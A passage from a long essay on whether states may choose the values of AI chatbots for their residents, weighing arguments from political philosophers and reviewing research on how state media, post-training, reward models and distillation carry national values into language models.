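2. Models shape a people's culture and what its members know about public affairs.
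3. Without local rules, foreign companies choose the models' values.
4. Therefore, a state may choose them for its residents.

### What each step assumes

Few governments would deny that peoples may govern themselves, but this right has limits. Susan Moller Okin's *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (1998) quotes the programme of the 1995 world conference on women in Beijing, which gives states a duty to protect all human rights whatever their political or cultural system. It is also unclear who counts as a people. Chandran Kukathas's *Liberalism and Multiculturalism* (1998) mentions Tamil separatists in Sri Lanka and Basque separatists in Spain. If the Basques are a people, they could claim the right to choose a model's values themselves rather than leave the choice to the Spanish government.

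The step about culture is an empirical claim. Leibo and colleagues cite research showing that people depend on knowledge they get from others without understanding why it works. That research was about people learning from other people, but a teenager who asks a chatbot how to behave at a funeral may well pick up norms in the same way. The claim also supports the other side, because the more a model influences people, the more reason the public has to care who sets its values and the more dangerous it is to let a government set them. If models hardly change anyone's mind, foreign models do little harm and replacing them with national ones brings little benefit.

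Somebody has to choose a model's values, because no model is neutral. The argument about foreign companies is right about that, but it leaves out schools, churches, trade unions, local companies and users, who could all choose instead.

Even if all three premises are true, they support only part of the conclusion. "May choose" could mean that a state may pay for a model of its own, that it may set terms for the models in its schools, or that it may ban every model with other values. The premises support the first two fairly well. If they also justified a ban, they would justify banning foreign novels, which also shape culture and come from abroad. A defender of the argument could answer that a novel is the same for every reader, while a model gives millions of people private answers that outsiders can't easily compare. That difference is a good reason to make developers disclose their models'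 values, but a weaker reason to let the state choose those values.

### Democracy, culture and domination

The democratic version of the argument is that people should have a say in decisions that strongly affect them. If half of a country's teenagers ask the same model about love and marriage, the developer's choices affect the whole country, and voting is the usual way to give everyone a say.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick attacked the principle that people should have a say in decisions that strongly affect them in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men propose to the same woman, her decision strongly affects all of them, but nobody thinks they should get a vote. Nozick also argues that people who borrow a bus for a year and build their lives around it don't gain a say in whether the owner takes it back. By the same reasoning, a country that has come to rely on a foreign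 company's model has no right to decide what the company does with it.

Democrats have a good answer to the bus example. Legislatures regulate how owners run their banks and power stations, partly because so many people depend on those services. The marriage example is harder to answer. A woman seems entitled to decide for herself whom to ask for advice about her marriage, just as she decides about the marriage itself, and it's hard to see why her neighbours should vote on that choice.

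The cultural version starts from what a culture does for its members. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka argues that people need a "societal culture" to have real choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this idea, which refers to a culture that offers people meaningful ways of life across the full range of human activities. Another Canadian, Charles Taylor, defends Quebec's wish to keep a French-speaking society alive for generations to come. A small country could make the same case for protecting its language and customs from the influence of foreign chatbots. And if standards of evidence are local too, as Leibo and colleagues hold, a foreign model could get every fact right and still teach its users to argue in a foreign way.

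A state that chose the values of its residents' AI models would be extending an existing practice. Patten observes in *Populist Multiculturalism* that states, including liberal democracies, often use law to promote a national culture that matches the majority's. But as the encyclopedia points out, culture in general can be valuable to people without every practice in it being good.

Kukathas thinks the state should keep the peace and stay out of culture altogether, letting cultures flourish or die out according to what their members do. He gives an example from Australia in 1993, when immigrants from the former Yugoslavia and people of Macedonian descent disagreed about who could call themselves Macedonian. The government ruled on the question, and the dispute turned violent. It's much harder to compromise over whose identity is official than over money. A ministry that wrote approved answers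 about marriage for AI models would invite the same sort of fight.

Taylor objects that a state that does nothing still favours the majority, whose culture tends to absorb smaller ones. Kukathas admits that this happens and calls it the way of the world. This admission weakens his case more when applied to AI, because most nations are minorities compared with the users of English and Chinese, and another culture could absorb them if their states do nothing.

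The anti-domination version of the argument is that a company able to change what a whole country hears about its own elections has power over that country, even if it never uses that power. Putin's warning about models trained on foreign values is an argument of this kind. Qatar's wish to revise culturally sensitive parts of its system without asking a supplier is a milder example.

Former colonies have particular reason to take the argument seriously. *Is feminism bad for multiculturalism?* (Kukathas, 2001) begins with a passage from the Nigerian novelist Chinua Achebe about white men who brought a religion and then a government. Kukathas argues that accommodating different cultures slows social change and gives people time to adjust. A country might reasonably want that time before a handful of American and Chinese models become its main source of advice.

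The objection to one company controlling everyone's answers is probably the best argument for state authority, because it holds even if the state has no idea which values are right. But it also applies to one ministry controlling them. It supports having several suppliers, local copies that nobody abroad can switch off, and rules on disclosure, but it gives the state no particular reason to write the answers itself.

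### When the state does not speak for its people

All three versions start from what a people may do and draw a conclusion about what its government may do. Under the reported plan for a ChatGPT in the Emirates that follows the monarchy's political line, the monarchy's choices could differ greatly from those the people would make. Elections reduce this difference but don't eliminate it, since very few voters choose a party for its policy on chatbots.

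Kukathas explains that the gap tends to persist because people who are good at capturing power in a small group are also well placed to capture it in the state, and because elites often have more in common with each other than with the people they claim to represent. Nozick argues that giving a state more functions to stop the powerful from misusing it makes control of the state more valuable. An office that decides what every chatbot says about family life would attract people who want to decide what chatbots say about the government.

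The usual reply is that private developers have no public mandate either. Nobody in Estonia voted for OpenAI's Model Spec, and voters can at least remove a democratic government. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks leaving the choice to companies is neutral, but it doesn't show that a ministry has a mandate to choose.

Companies and states also differ in what they can do to people who disagree. For Kukathas, a group's authority over its members rests on their going along with it while free to leave, which he calls minimal legitimacy. A chatbot company with real competitors has some of this legitimacy, but a ministry that bans those competitors has given it up. The company's claim is weaker if all the available models have nearly the same values, because users then can't switch to one with different values.

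### Minorities inside a patch

*The Liberal Archipelago* (Kukathas, 2003) describes a free society as competing and overlapping jurisdictions rather than a hierarchy. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021), a review of the book, explains that the islands are associations, which can enforce their rules on their members. People who won't comply leave or are expelled, and a liberal society is the sea that lets them move between islands. Nozick's "framework for utopia" is similar. He thinks people are too different for any single community to be best for all of them, so the ideal is a framework in which anyone can found a community and nobody has to stay in one.

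Neither Nozick's theory nor Kukathas's supports national value mandates, though both seem to favor a patchwork of local values. Nozick would let a small community restrict which books circulate among its members but denies a nation the same power, because people in a nation can mostly avoid those who live differently and members of a small community can't. Kukathas writes that liberalism cannot accommodate a state dedicated to some substantive goal. Both would therefore accept a strict chatbot that a church runs for its members and oppose one that a government imposes on everyone.

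Okin thought that cultural and religious groups had too much freedom. They are often most eager to control the law on marriage, divorce, custody and inheritance, so respecting their customs affects women and girls more than men and boys. She also doubted that going along with a custom is good evidence that someone agrees with it. Someone taught since childhood that she is inferior may accept her position because she has no power or doesn't think she deserves better.

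They disagreed most concretely about forced marriage. Kukathas held that an immigrant community in Britain may try to live by its customs, but that a court should annul a forced marriage if the bride appeals. Okin replied that families have many ways to stop a daughter from appealing, so parents would learn from this rule that they may force her if they can get away with it. She wanted the state to make clear, through education and if necessary punishment, that it would not tolerate the practice.

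In his 2001 reply, Kukathas concedes that his theory tolerates the differences in power that Okin describes, but he doubts that a stronger state would correct them. He cites the Australian officials who took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families and placed them in white foster homes, in most cases believing they were helping. He also argues that if the state dismisses what women say they want because their upbringing shaped it, the state takes away their voice too.

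In *Varied Moral World*, Parekh supports him on that last point. Parekh writes that some Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands freely wore a headscarf to reassure their parents and to show the boys at school how they wanted to be treated. An outsider who saw only submission would have misunderstood them. Still, central power sometimes protects the weak. Leibo and colleagues mention the desegregation of American schools, which the federal government had to enforce against local resistance.

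Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, criticises both sides for overlooking the state's own role in making women vulnerable within their groups. That criticism matters even more for AI, because here the state itself sets the custom. The bride in Britain can turn to a court above her community, but a woman whose government has told every model to defer to her parents has no higher authority at home unless the constitution gives her one.

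The state's best reply is that any model with values will disappoint somebody. A foreign model that tells everyone to put their own happiness first also disappoints people who don't think that way, and the survey evidence showed that a single global model could disagree with more people than local ones do. This reply works against a single global model but not against letting people choose among several, which would leave fewer of them with a model they reject.

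### Losing the means to object

Most laws leave people able to argue against them. A driver who thinks a speed limit is too low can read about accident rates and write to a newspaper. A rule about what models say can affect which arguments people come across. If people get much of their information from models, and every model presents the rule as common sense, fewer people will think of objecting, and those who do will find less information to support their case.

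Kymlicka, as Okin quotes him, thinks people need both the right to question their traditions and the social conditions that make them able to do it, such as a liberal education. Nozick has a similar worry about children. Under his framework, somebody must make sure that children know about other ways of life, even if their community would prefer that they didn't, but he leaves open how to do this.

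Governments can reply that they have always influenced what people know by setting school curricula and funding broadcasters, and that plenty of citizens who grew up with both still vote governments out. This is true, but it depends on people having other books and channels. A state that relies on this argument should therefore leave some things outside its control, including its model's ability to tell users what the rule requires, who made it, what its critics say and how to get it changed. A conservative government could accept this without giving up its view of the family. A government that refused would be protecting itself from criticism, which the argument from self-government doesn't justify.

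### What leaving means for an AI user

Kukathas and Nozick both rely heavily on the right to leave. In her later article *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), Okin asks whether that right is realistic. A girl of 16 with no income may be free to leave her religious community, but if leaving means losing everyone she knows, the freedom isn't worth much. Nozick saw part of the problem. He thought it much harder to tell people to leave a community that has changed around them than to tell newcomers not to join.

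For someone who dislikes the values of the local models, leaving can mean three quite different things.

Emigrating is the hardest way to avoid a state's value requirements. It requires money, a visa, usually another language, and leaving home. Hardly anyone would do it just to get different answers from a chatbot, so a resident's decision to stay is almost no evidence that they accept the rule.

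Switching models may take a few minutes. In this respect Okin's objection is weaker for AI than for religion, since a woman can ask a different model about her marriage without telling her family or losing a friend. But she has to know that the other model would answer differently, and it has to be available in her language at a price she can afford. Some people can't switch at all. A pupil uses the model the school has chosen, and a patient uses the one in the clinic's app. Switching also changes only the answers she gets, so her father still gets the official view if he asks the official model whether she should obey him.

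*Running an open-weight model* can work even where a government blocks foreign services, because nobody can withdraw a copy that is already on a laptop. It takes some skill and a decent computer, and the models that fit on a laptop are less capable than the best ones. Groups can manage this more easily than individuals, since one volunteer with a server could provide a model for a whole congregation or women's group. But if the law punishes people for using unapproved models, they could risk as much as people who leave a religion.

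### The same rule in three patches

Suppose three countries adopt the same rule for local models. When a user asks for family advice, the model should favour keeping the family together and give a lot of weight to parents' wishes, but it must still help anyone who faces violence. A 19-year-old woman asks whether to marry a man her parents like and she doesn't, and in all three countries the model suggests that she give him a serious chance.

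In the first country, voters approved the rule in a referendum by 60 to 40 percent, and people may use other models. In the second, a ministry wrote the rule, and people may still use other models. In the third, a ministry wrote the rule and banned all models that don't follow it.

| Objection | Referendum, other models allowed | Ministry, other models allowed | Ministry, other models banned |
|---|---|---|---|
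| The state may not speak for its people | Weak, if people can vote again | Applies | Applies, and disagreement is hard to see |
| Minorities lose | Applies mainly to people who can't switch | Applies mainly to people who can't switch | Applies to everyone who disagrees |
| Control removes the means of contesting it | Mostly doesn't apply | Weak, but grows if the official model dominates | Applies |

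The referendum addresses most, but not all, of the worry about who speaks for the people. Voters approved a general principle, but officials will decide what counts as "a lot of weight". Okin would also ask who voted for it. She points out that older women often defend customs that restricted them, partly because questioning what shaped their whole lives is painful and partly because their standing depends on having followed the rules. Their votes could help impose the rule on 19-year-olds. Kukathas would answer that these women mean what they say and that their votes should count in full. He seems right about the votes, but that doesn't settle what the 19-year-old should hear. She can ask another model, and she shouldn't need her parents' permission to do so.

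When a ministry wrote the rule but other models remain available, the government is much like a company with a popular product. It has little mandate and little power over anyone who can switch. Unlike a company, however, a ministry can put its model in every school and clinic at public expense. The more it does so, the less useful the other models are to the people who most need them. It would help a good deal if schools had to offer a second model, or at least tell pupils that the official one follows a rule.

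All three objections apply fully in the country with the ban. The 19-year-old can emigrate, run a forbidden model, or accept the answer. The government can't defend itself by saying that foreign companies have no mandate, because those companies never stopped her from using someone else's model. If it adopted the rule to free its people from foreign control, it has replaced the foreign supplier and taken away their ability to switch.

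The ban also eliminates useful information about what people prefer. Nozick distinguished design devices, which produce a single plan for society by reasoning, from filter devices, which let people try many arrangements and abandon those that don't suit them. Where other models are available, the government can see whether people keep using the official one for family advice. Continued use wouldn't prove that they like it, since many people never change a default, but a mass departure would be hard to ignore. Under the ban, everyone uses an approved model, so their use of it doesn't show whether they would choose it over the alternatives.

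Firm belief in the rule does not justify banning the alternatives. Nozick contrasted "missionary" utopians, who want to persuade everyone to live in one way, with "imperialistic" ones, who are willing to force them. A missionary government could advertise its model, fund it generously and hope that the 19-year-old's friends recommend it.

A vote wouldn't justify the ban either. If 60 percent of voters approved both the rule and the ban, the country would have a better claim to speak for its majority than the two ministries do. But the other 40 percent would be worse off than people who disagree with a ministry and can use another model. They could still campaign to reverse the decision, but only in a country where the advice from every legal model was to listen to your parents.

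## How one country's values enter another country's models

A government that bans foreign models can still end up with foreign values in domestic ones, because a developer can train on public text that another state has shaped, start from a base model that a foreign company trained for its own market, or teach its model with a foreign model's answers. A Vietnamese company could do all three if it trained Alibaba's Qwen on more web text and then fine-tuned it on answers from ChatGPT. Filtering the web text would not undo Qwen's earlier training, and the influence of ChatGPT's answers would remain even if the company replaced Qwen.

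### Chinese state media in the training text

The best evidence on public text comes from Waight and colleagues, who published six linked studies in *Nature* in May 2026. They began with China because its control of the news leaves traces researchers can follow. The Communist Party's Publicity Department gives newspapers scripts to print, and some of the researchers had earlier identified about 530,000 articles based on such scripts. Waight and colleagues added about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

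They then looked for the same wording in CulturaX, an open collection of web text with about 189 million documents in Chinese. For each document, they listed every run of five words and compared the list with those of the state articles. If *a* and *b* hold the counts of each run in two documents, then

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The threshold for a match was a similarity of 0.2, which two documents reach if each contains 500 different runs and they share 100 of them. Two research assistants checked pairs just above that threshold. One judged that 86 percent of them involved copying, and the other judged that 95 percent did.

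About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned the country's leaders or political institutions, between 3 and 24 percent matched, while the share for documents on soccer or the weather was close to the overall rate.

Companies don't publish the training data of their commercial models, so the researchers tested what those models had memorised. They took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles, gave each model the first ten words, and checked how closely it reproduced the rest. In January 2025, GPT and Claude models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web text. The companies therefore probably trained these models on state-coordinated text, though this test can't show whether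 the text affected the views expressed in the models' answers.

Blocking official websites would not keep such text out, because only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. State wording spreads through other outlets, and not only in China. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media via causal inference* estimates that when other Russian outlets used a quotation after state-controlled media had, the state media caused them to use it in about 24 percent of cases. The figure for the radio station Echo of Moscow was about the same. Searching for copied wording, as Waight and colleagues did, would catch more than blocking websites. But no filter can restore the criticism that censors have deleted, so a developer would also need to find independent writing in the language, or translate some.

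### Adding state news to a model

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave extra pretraining to copies of Llama 2, an older Meta model trained on very little Chinese. They trained one copy on state-scripted news, another on unscripted news from the same controlled press, matched by topic and date, and a third on general Chinese web text. Each copy was trained on up to 64,000 documents and then went through the same ordinary post-training in English. They then used GPT-4o to compare the copies' answers to 144 political questions with those of a Llama 2 that had only the post-training.

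After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80 percent of the time when asked in Chinese. Training on the other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When the researchers asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web text answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news answered that China was a democratic country.

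This is the clearest causal result of the six studies, since the copies differed only in their training text. It also shows that a slant from pretraining can survive post-training that doesn't address it. But it doesn't establish how much state text has changed ChatGPT. Llama 2 was trained on the state's articles last, which probably gave them more influence than they would have in a company's normal training run, where they are mixed with other text.

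The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, but the researchers also found it in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese, and to a lesser extent in Korean. A Japanese user could therefore get a more favourable account of Beijing because of articles that the Publicity Department wrote for readers in China.

### The same question in Chinese and English

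If commercial models have absorbed Chinese state media, their answers should favour the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English. In November 2023, Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants couldn't tell each answer's original language. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8 percent, no different from guessing.

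In spring 2024, the team used AI judges to repeat the comparison with more models. The Chinese version was more favourable in 68.8 percent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. Larger models showed the difference more strongly. Results were similar for about 950 questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or Chinese question-and-answer sites.

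The researchers also studied a sample of political requests that Chinese-speaking users made to ChatGPT. Half asked for help writing something, such as a school essay or a text for work, and only 30 percent asked for information or an opinion. A slanted answer can therefore reach people who never used the chatbot, and some of this writing will presumably end up on the web, where later models train on it.

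These comparisons show that changing the language changes the answer, but not why. Chinese writers might describe their own country more favorably even without state influence, or companies might put less work into post-training in Chinese. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six.

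### Thirty-seven countries

The sixth study checked whether the pattern holds outside China. The researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their main language, such as Denmark, Vietnam and Turkmenistan, so that the local press would supply much of the text about local politics. In January and February 2025, they asked four GPT and Claude models roughly 134 questions on each country, in English and in the local language.

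In countries with little press freedom, the models described the government more favourably in the local language than in English. In those with the freest press, the language made no difference or the local answers were slightly more critical. The pattern held when the researchers compared the local answers with Chinese or Spanish ones instead of English. It did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so these languages don't simply make models describe every government more favourably.

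This result is a correlation. Countries with a controlled press differ from Denmark in many other ways, including how much they publish online, and the researchers couldn't change a country's press freedom to see what happened.

The models in these audits are now old, but Waight and colleagues have since repeated the main tests on current ones. Every newer model still gave more pro-government answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable where press freedom was lower, with a correlation of −0.89. The newer models also completed far more of the state-media phrases than the older ones did. Of the nine current models they compared, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages.

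### Whether every dominant culture does the same

Singling out China may seem unfair, since every state and large culture shapes what people write. The flyingpenguin blog post *State Media Control Influences LLMs* objects that the study's criteria apply equally to American narratives in English, such as flattering stories about George Washington.

Waight and colleagues partly agree, writing that any institution that can publish a lot of consistent text, including companies and religious denominations, could influence models. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries, they found signs that public health agencies also influence models. Few people would call a vaccination schedule propaganda, so influence by this route isn't always bad.

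But two of their results are hard to explain by national pride alone. Models would praise the Danish government in Danish if every language favoured its own country, but they don't. And scripted news changed Llama 2 more than unscripted news on similar subjects did, although Chinese newspapers printed both for Chinese readers.

The study provides much less evidence about American influence. English was the main standard of comparison, so a slant in the English answers would look like neutrality. The United States isn't among the 37 countries either, because most English speakers live elsewhere. When the researchers asked about the American and British governments, the Chinese and English answers showed no clear difference in favourability, which is some evidence that English text doesn't pull models strongly towards those governments. However, American culture can also pass on values that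 questions about leaders and parliaments wouldn't detect, such as the assumption that a daughter should choose her own career.

### How much comes from post-training

Comparing a model before and after post-training can separate the influence of the training text from the developer's later choices. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, made this comparison for seven small open-weight models, four of them Chinese, and concluded that geopolitical slant comes from post-training.

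They wrote short scenarios about conflicts between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and the other country shoots it down. The model had to say which country had acted more justifiably, and in a separate question which had acted less justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and order, and kept the 31 scenarios in which models usually gave consistent answers to the two questions. A model's score is based on the probability it gives to each answer:

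$$s = \ln\frac{P(\text{China})}{P(\text{other country})}$$

A score of 0 is neutral, and a score of +1 means that the model favours China by odds of about 2.7 to 1. These are the average scores of the Chinese models in English:

| Model | Developer | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM-4 | Zhipu AI | −1.47 | −0.10 |
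| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen went from roughly neutral to favouring China by about 18 to 1. It preferred an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, to one called Bretherland. Instructing it to be neutral reduced its preference for China by only 36 to 56 percent, depending on the question. But Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China, and Yi moved away from China. All three Western models, from Meta, Google and Mistral, moved against China, so a company in Jakarta that builds on one of them may inherit a slant as well.

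The size of these effects depends on the test. When Qwen could write a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, it picked China about as often as China's opponent. With only seven models, the link between a developer's country and the direction of the shift could also be partly chance.

Other evidence does suggest that post-training is important to political censorship. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares the internal activity of the base and finished versions of Qwen 2.5. After the researchers trained the base version to match the finished one on harmless prompts, the two still differed sharply on sensitive Chinese topics. The same procedure produced no such difference for Llama 2. According to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), DeepSeek built both versions of R1 on the same base model, but only the later version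 relied heavily on official stock phrases. Waight and colleagues found that R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99 percent of their questions. Public web text alone can hardly explain so wide a gap, since both companies can use the same web.

The two accounts conflict less than Bladon and Bent's title suggests. Their scenarios leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, the topics where state-shaped text should matter most. All seven base models also moved towards China when the questions were in Chinese, most of them only slightly. State media in the training text could have caused that shift, but so could the translations, which imitated the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency. Public text probably gives many models a mild slant, especially in Chinese, and some developers probably add a much stronger one.

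A foreign developer can therefore avoid much of this influence by starting from a model's base version, which hasn't had post-training. It isn't always easy to check whether a version has had post-training, though. GLM-4's supposed base version behaved so differently from the other base models that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already received some instruction training.

### What survives retraining

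Retraining a borrowed model doesn't automatically replace its values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, start from the standard mathematics of preference training, which rewards some answers more than others while keeping the model close to its starting point. It implies that for a question *x* and two possible answers, *a* and *b*,

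$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(b\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(b\mid x)}\; e^{\beta\,[r(a)-r(b)]}$$

Here π is the probability of an answer, *r* is its reward, and β sets how strongly the reward counts. If the rewards for *a* and *b* are equal, the last term is 1 and the odds don't change. A base model that gives one of two acceptable answers three times as often as the other will keep doing so unless the training data rewards the other more. Bhatia and colleagues found that standard preference data rarely does this.

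The rewards can carry inherited values too, because they usually come from a reward model, which is a retrained language model. Christian and colleagues had reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Google's Gemma tended to give higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom". The pretrained Gemma and Llama models already differed in the same way.

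The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. In another team's models, a clear gap remained after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because that team's method preserves more of the original model.

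One-word answers are very different from advice about a marriage, and the experiment covered only two kinds of values. Still, it shows that a country can write its own principles and then import values through the model that grades the answers. This is a risk for projects like Switzerland's. The inherited differences don't consistently follow national lines, though. Llama and Gemma are both American, but they differed, and Qwen leaned even further towards relationships than Gemma did.

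Retraining seems to remove much of the refusal and hedging that Chinese models show on political questions. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, found at least 19 open models that Japanese companies had adapted from Qwen or DeepSeek. They tested four of the Qwen-based ones, along with 17 Chinese and four Western models, on 300 questions from a Chinese test set about threats to the political system, the nation's image and its unity. The Chinese models refused or hedged in 40.7 percent of their answers, the Japanese adaptations in 11.7 percent and the Western models in 5.8 percent.

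The Japanese versions were thus about five sixths of the way from the Chinese average to the Western one. But the Chinese group included other model families, so its average isn't an exact baseline for the models the Japanese developers started with. The researchers also counted refusals by looking for set phrases, which would miss a model that answers with Beijing's position instead of refusing. They asked every question in Chinese, which most Japanese customers wouldn't use.

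*Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, looked for that subtler slant, including in answers about religion and culture. The researchers tested models from ten companies, some Chinese and some building on Chinese models, and found that none was completely free of official guidance. Developers who adapted Chinese models struggled to remove it. The study is qualitative, so it is better evidence that such traces exist than of how common they are, and the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency funded it. The researchers also mention cases in India, Malaysia and the Emirates where local versions of Chinese models censored human rights content or promoted narrower definitions of rights. Local retraining can therefore add another government's restrictions to existing ones.

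Companies can retrain a model to reduce its slant, but how much they remove depends partly on what they are willing to pay for. The American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 with a dataset based on 300 topics that China censors. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) notes that the cost discourages other companies, which retrain selectively. A company whose chatbot helps with tax forms has little reason to pay for better answers about Xinjiang.

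Values can also persist inside a model without showing in its answers. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1's internal workings before and after the training that makes it politically neutral. After this training, the model still distinguished between the two American parties internally, but this no longer affected what it wrote. If the same is true of other values, a model that passes a neutrality test could lose its neutrality when someone retrains it for another purpose.

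Ordinary retraining can change a model's political answers by accident. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that fine-tuning in itself shifted models' scores on two political questionnaires. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), researchers trained models to support sports teams from either the coasts or the South of the United States, expecting each model to adopt its region's politics. Both groups of models changed many of their political answers in similar ways, but neither moved towards either party. The models may simply have learned to state opinions. So if a Thai company retrains a Chinese model and its political answers change, the new answers aren't necessarily closer to Thai views.

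### Learning from another model's answers

Developers often train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. This can pass on values. For example, training on a set of ChatGPT conversations made a Llama model much more neutral on immigration. The evidence is mixed on whether distillation also passes on Chinese censorship. *R1dacted* reports that DeepSeek-R1's censorship carried over, but imperfectly. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that researchers at CTGT found it didn't carry over in the one pair of models they tested, though they couldn't explain why.

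*Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) gives a bias score of 0.246 to a Llama model trained on DeepSeek's answers. DeepSeek's own models scored 0.262 and 0.359, and three American models scored between 0.208 and 0.238. The Llama model's score falls between the two groups, which suggests that it inherited some of DeepSeek's bias. However, the study did not score the original Llama, so some or all of the bias could have been there before the training on DeepSeek's answers.

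The mixed results may depend on what the developers asked the teacher model. A set of 100,000 solved equations will contain few of the teacher's political views, while everyday conversations will contain many. Developers have more control over this data than over a base model's earlier training, because they can choose the questions, read the answers and throw out those they don't want. But it is much harder for them to notice what the teacher consistently leaves out.

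### From English into Chinese models, and back

Western values can also enter Chinese models. Pierson and Wang, in *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows*, report that Beijing worries about AI systems trained overwhelmingly on English data. Analysts told them that this makes Western views on human rights and Taiwan more likely to prevail. Chinese companies also rely heavily on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, partly because the government departments and companies that hold China's data don't share it. American companies such as Anthropic complain that this amounts to copying their technology. If the answers come from American models, Chinese developers may also be copying some American judgements.

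This would help to explain why the Chinese models in the GYROval benchmark gave much the same advice on everyday dilemmas as the American ones, and why none of Bladon and Bent's Chinese base models favoured China. But neither result proves this explanation. Bladon and Bent's Western base models were also close to neutral, and nobody has run an equivalent of the Llama 2 experiment with American news and a Chinese model.

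China restricts the data its own developers may train on, and it now wants to supply more of the training data others use. Its National Data Administration plans to build high-quality datasets in more than two dozen fields by the end of 2028 and share them abroad. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory already offers WanJuan, a large free data collection designed to fit "mainstream Chinese values". It has versions in Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese.

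A foreign developer can reject a dataset with a known source much more easily than it can filter out state wording that has spread across thousands of websites. But free, well-organised text is tempting when a language has little of it. Waight and colleagues expect an institution's text to influence models most when a language is scarce in the training data and used mainly in one country. Both are true of Thai, so text from WanJuan could influence a model's Thai answers much more than the same amount of English text would influence its English answers.

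## Whether local models are forming a patchwork or rival blocs

China's plan to share training data abroad is one of several offers that the large AI powers now make to smaller countries. The American government promotes complete packages of American AI to foreign buyers, and Chinese companies publish the weights of strong models for anyone to use. Whether the result is a patchwork or value blocs depends largely on what the smaller countries do with these offers, and there are reasonable arguments for expecting either.

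The argument for a patchwork:

1. Values differ between societies, and the differences last.
2. National borders roughly follow those differences.
3. Local models express the values of the people they serve.
4. The effects of one country's choices on other countries are small enough to manage.

The argument for value blocs:

1. Only a few suppliers make strong base models.
2. Their home governments tie the supply to alliances or ideology.
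3. Switching to another supplier is costly.
4. Governments treat models from the other side as threats.

Either argument fails if any one of its steps is false. Local values may differ widely, but local models don't form a patchwork unless they express those values. A supplier also can't hold a bloc together if countries can easily switch to another.

### Where national patches make sense

Societies disagree, and nothing in the survey evidence suggests that they will soon stop, but their disagreements follow national borders only loosely. Even on the importance of God, where countries differ a lot, about three quarters of the variance was among people in the same country.

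Institutions follow borders much more closely than opinions do. A devout pensioner in Kraków and her atheist grandson live under the same divorce law, use the same health service and fill in the same tax forms. A model that knows Polish law serves both better than one that assumes American law. The case for national patches is therefore good where the right answer depends on a country's institutions, but much weaker where it depends on a person's convictions.

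The claim that local models express local values has the least support. In the direct test on religion, locally built models matched their own populations no better than foreign models did, and a developer's country predicted almost nothing about the everyday advice its models gave. But this mostly shows that building a model locally doesn't by itself give it local values, and most national projects never wrote any values down. A government that tried harder might do better, provided it first asked its residents what they value.

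Spillovers are harder to manage when they involve politics than when they involve manners. A model that learns taarof, the Iranian custom of ritual politeness, harms nobody outside Iran. But training data and open weights can carry one state's political influence into other countries' models, and retraining reduces that influence only if developers look for it and are willing to pay.

### America's packages

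The American AI Exports Program carries out President Trump's 2025 order, which aims to "ensure that American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide", according to CyberScoop. In a Department of Commerce press release, William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, went slightly further, referring to "American technology, standards, and values". The programme is now called "American SI Exports" because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to AI.

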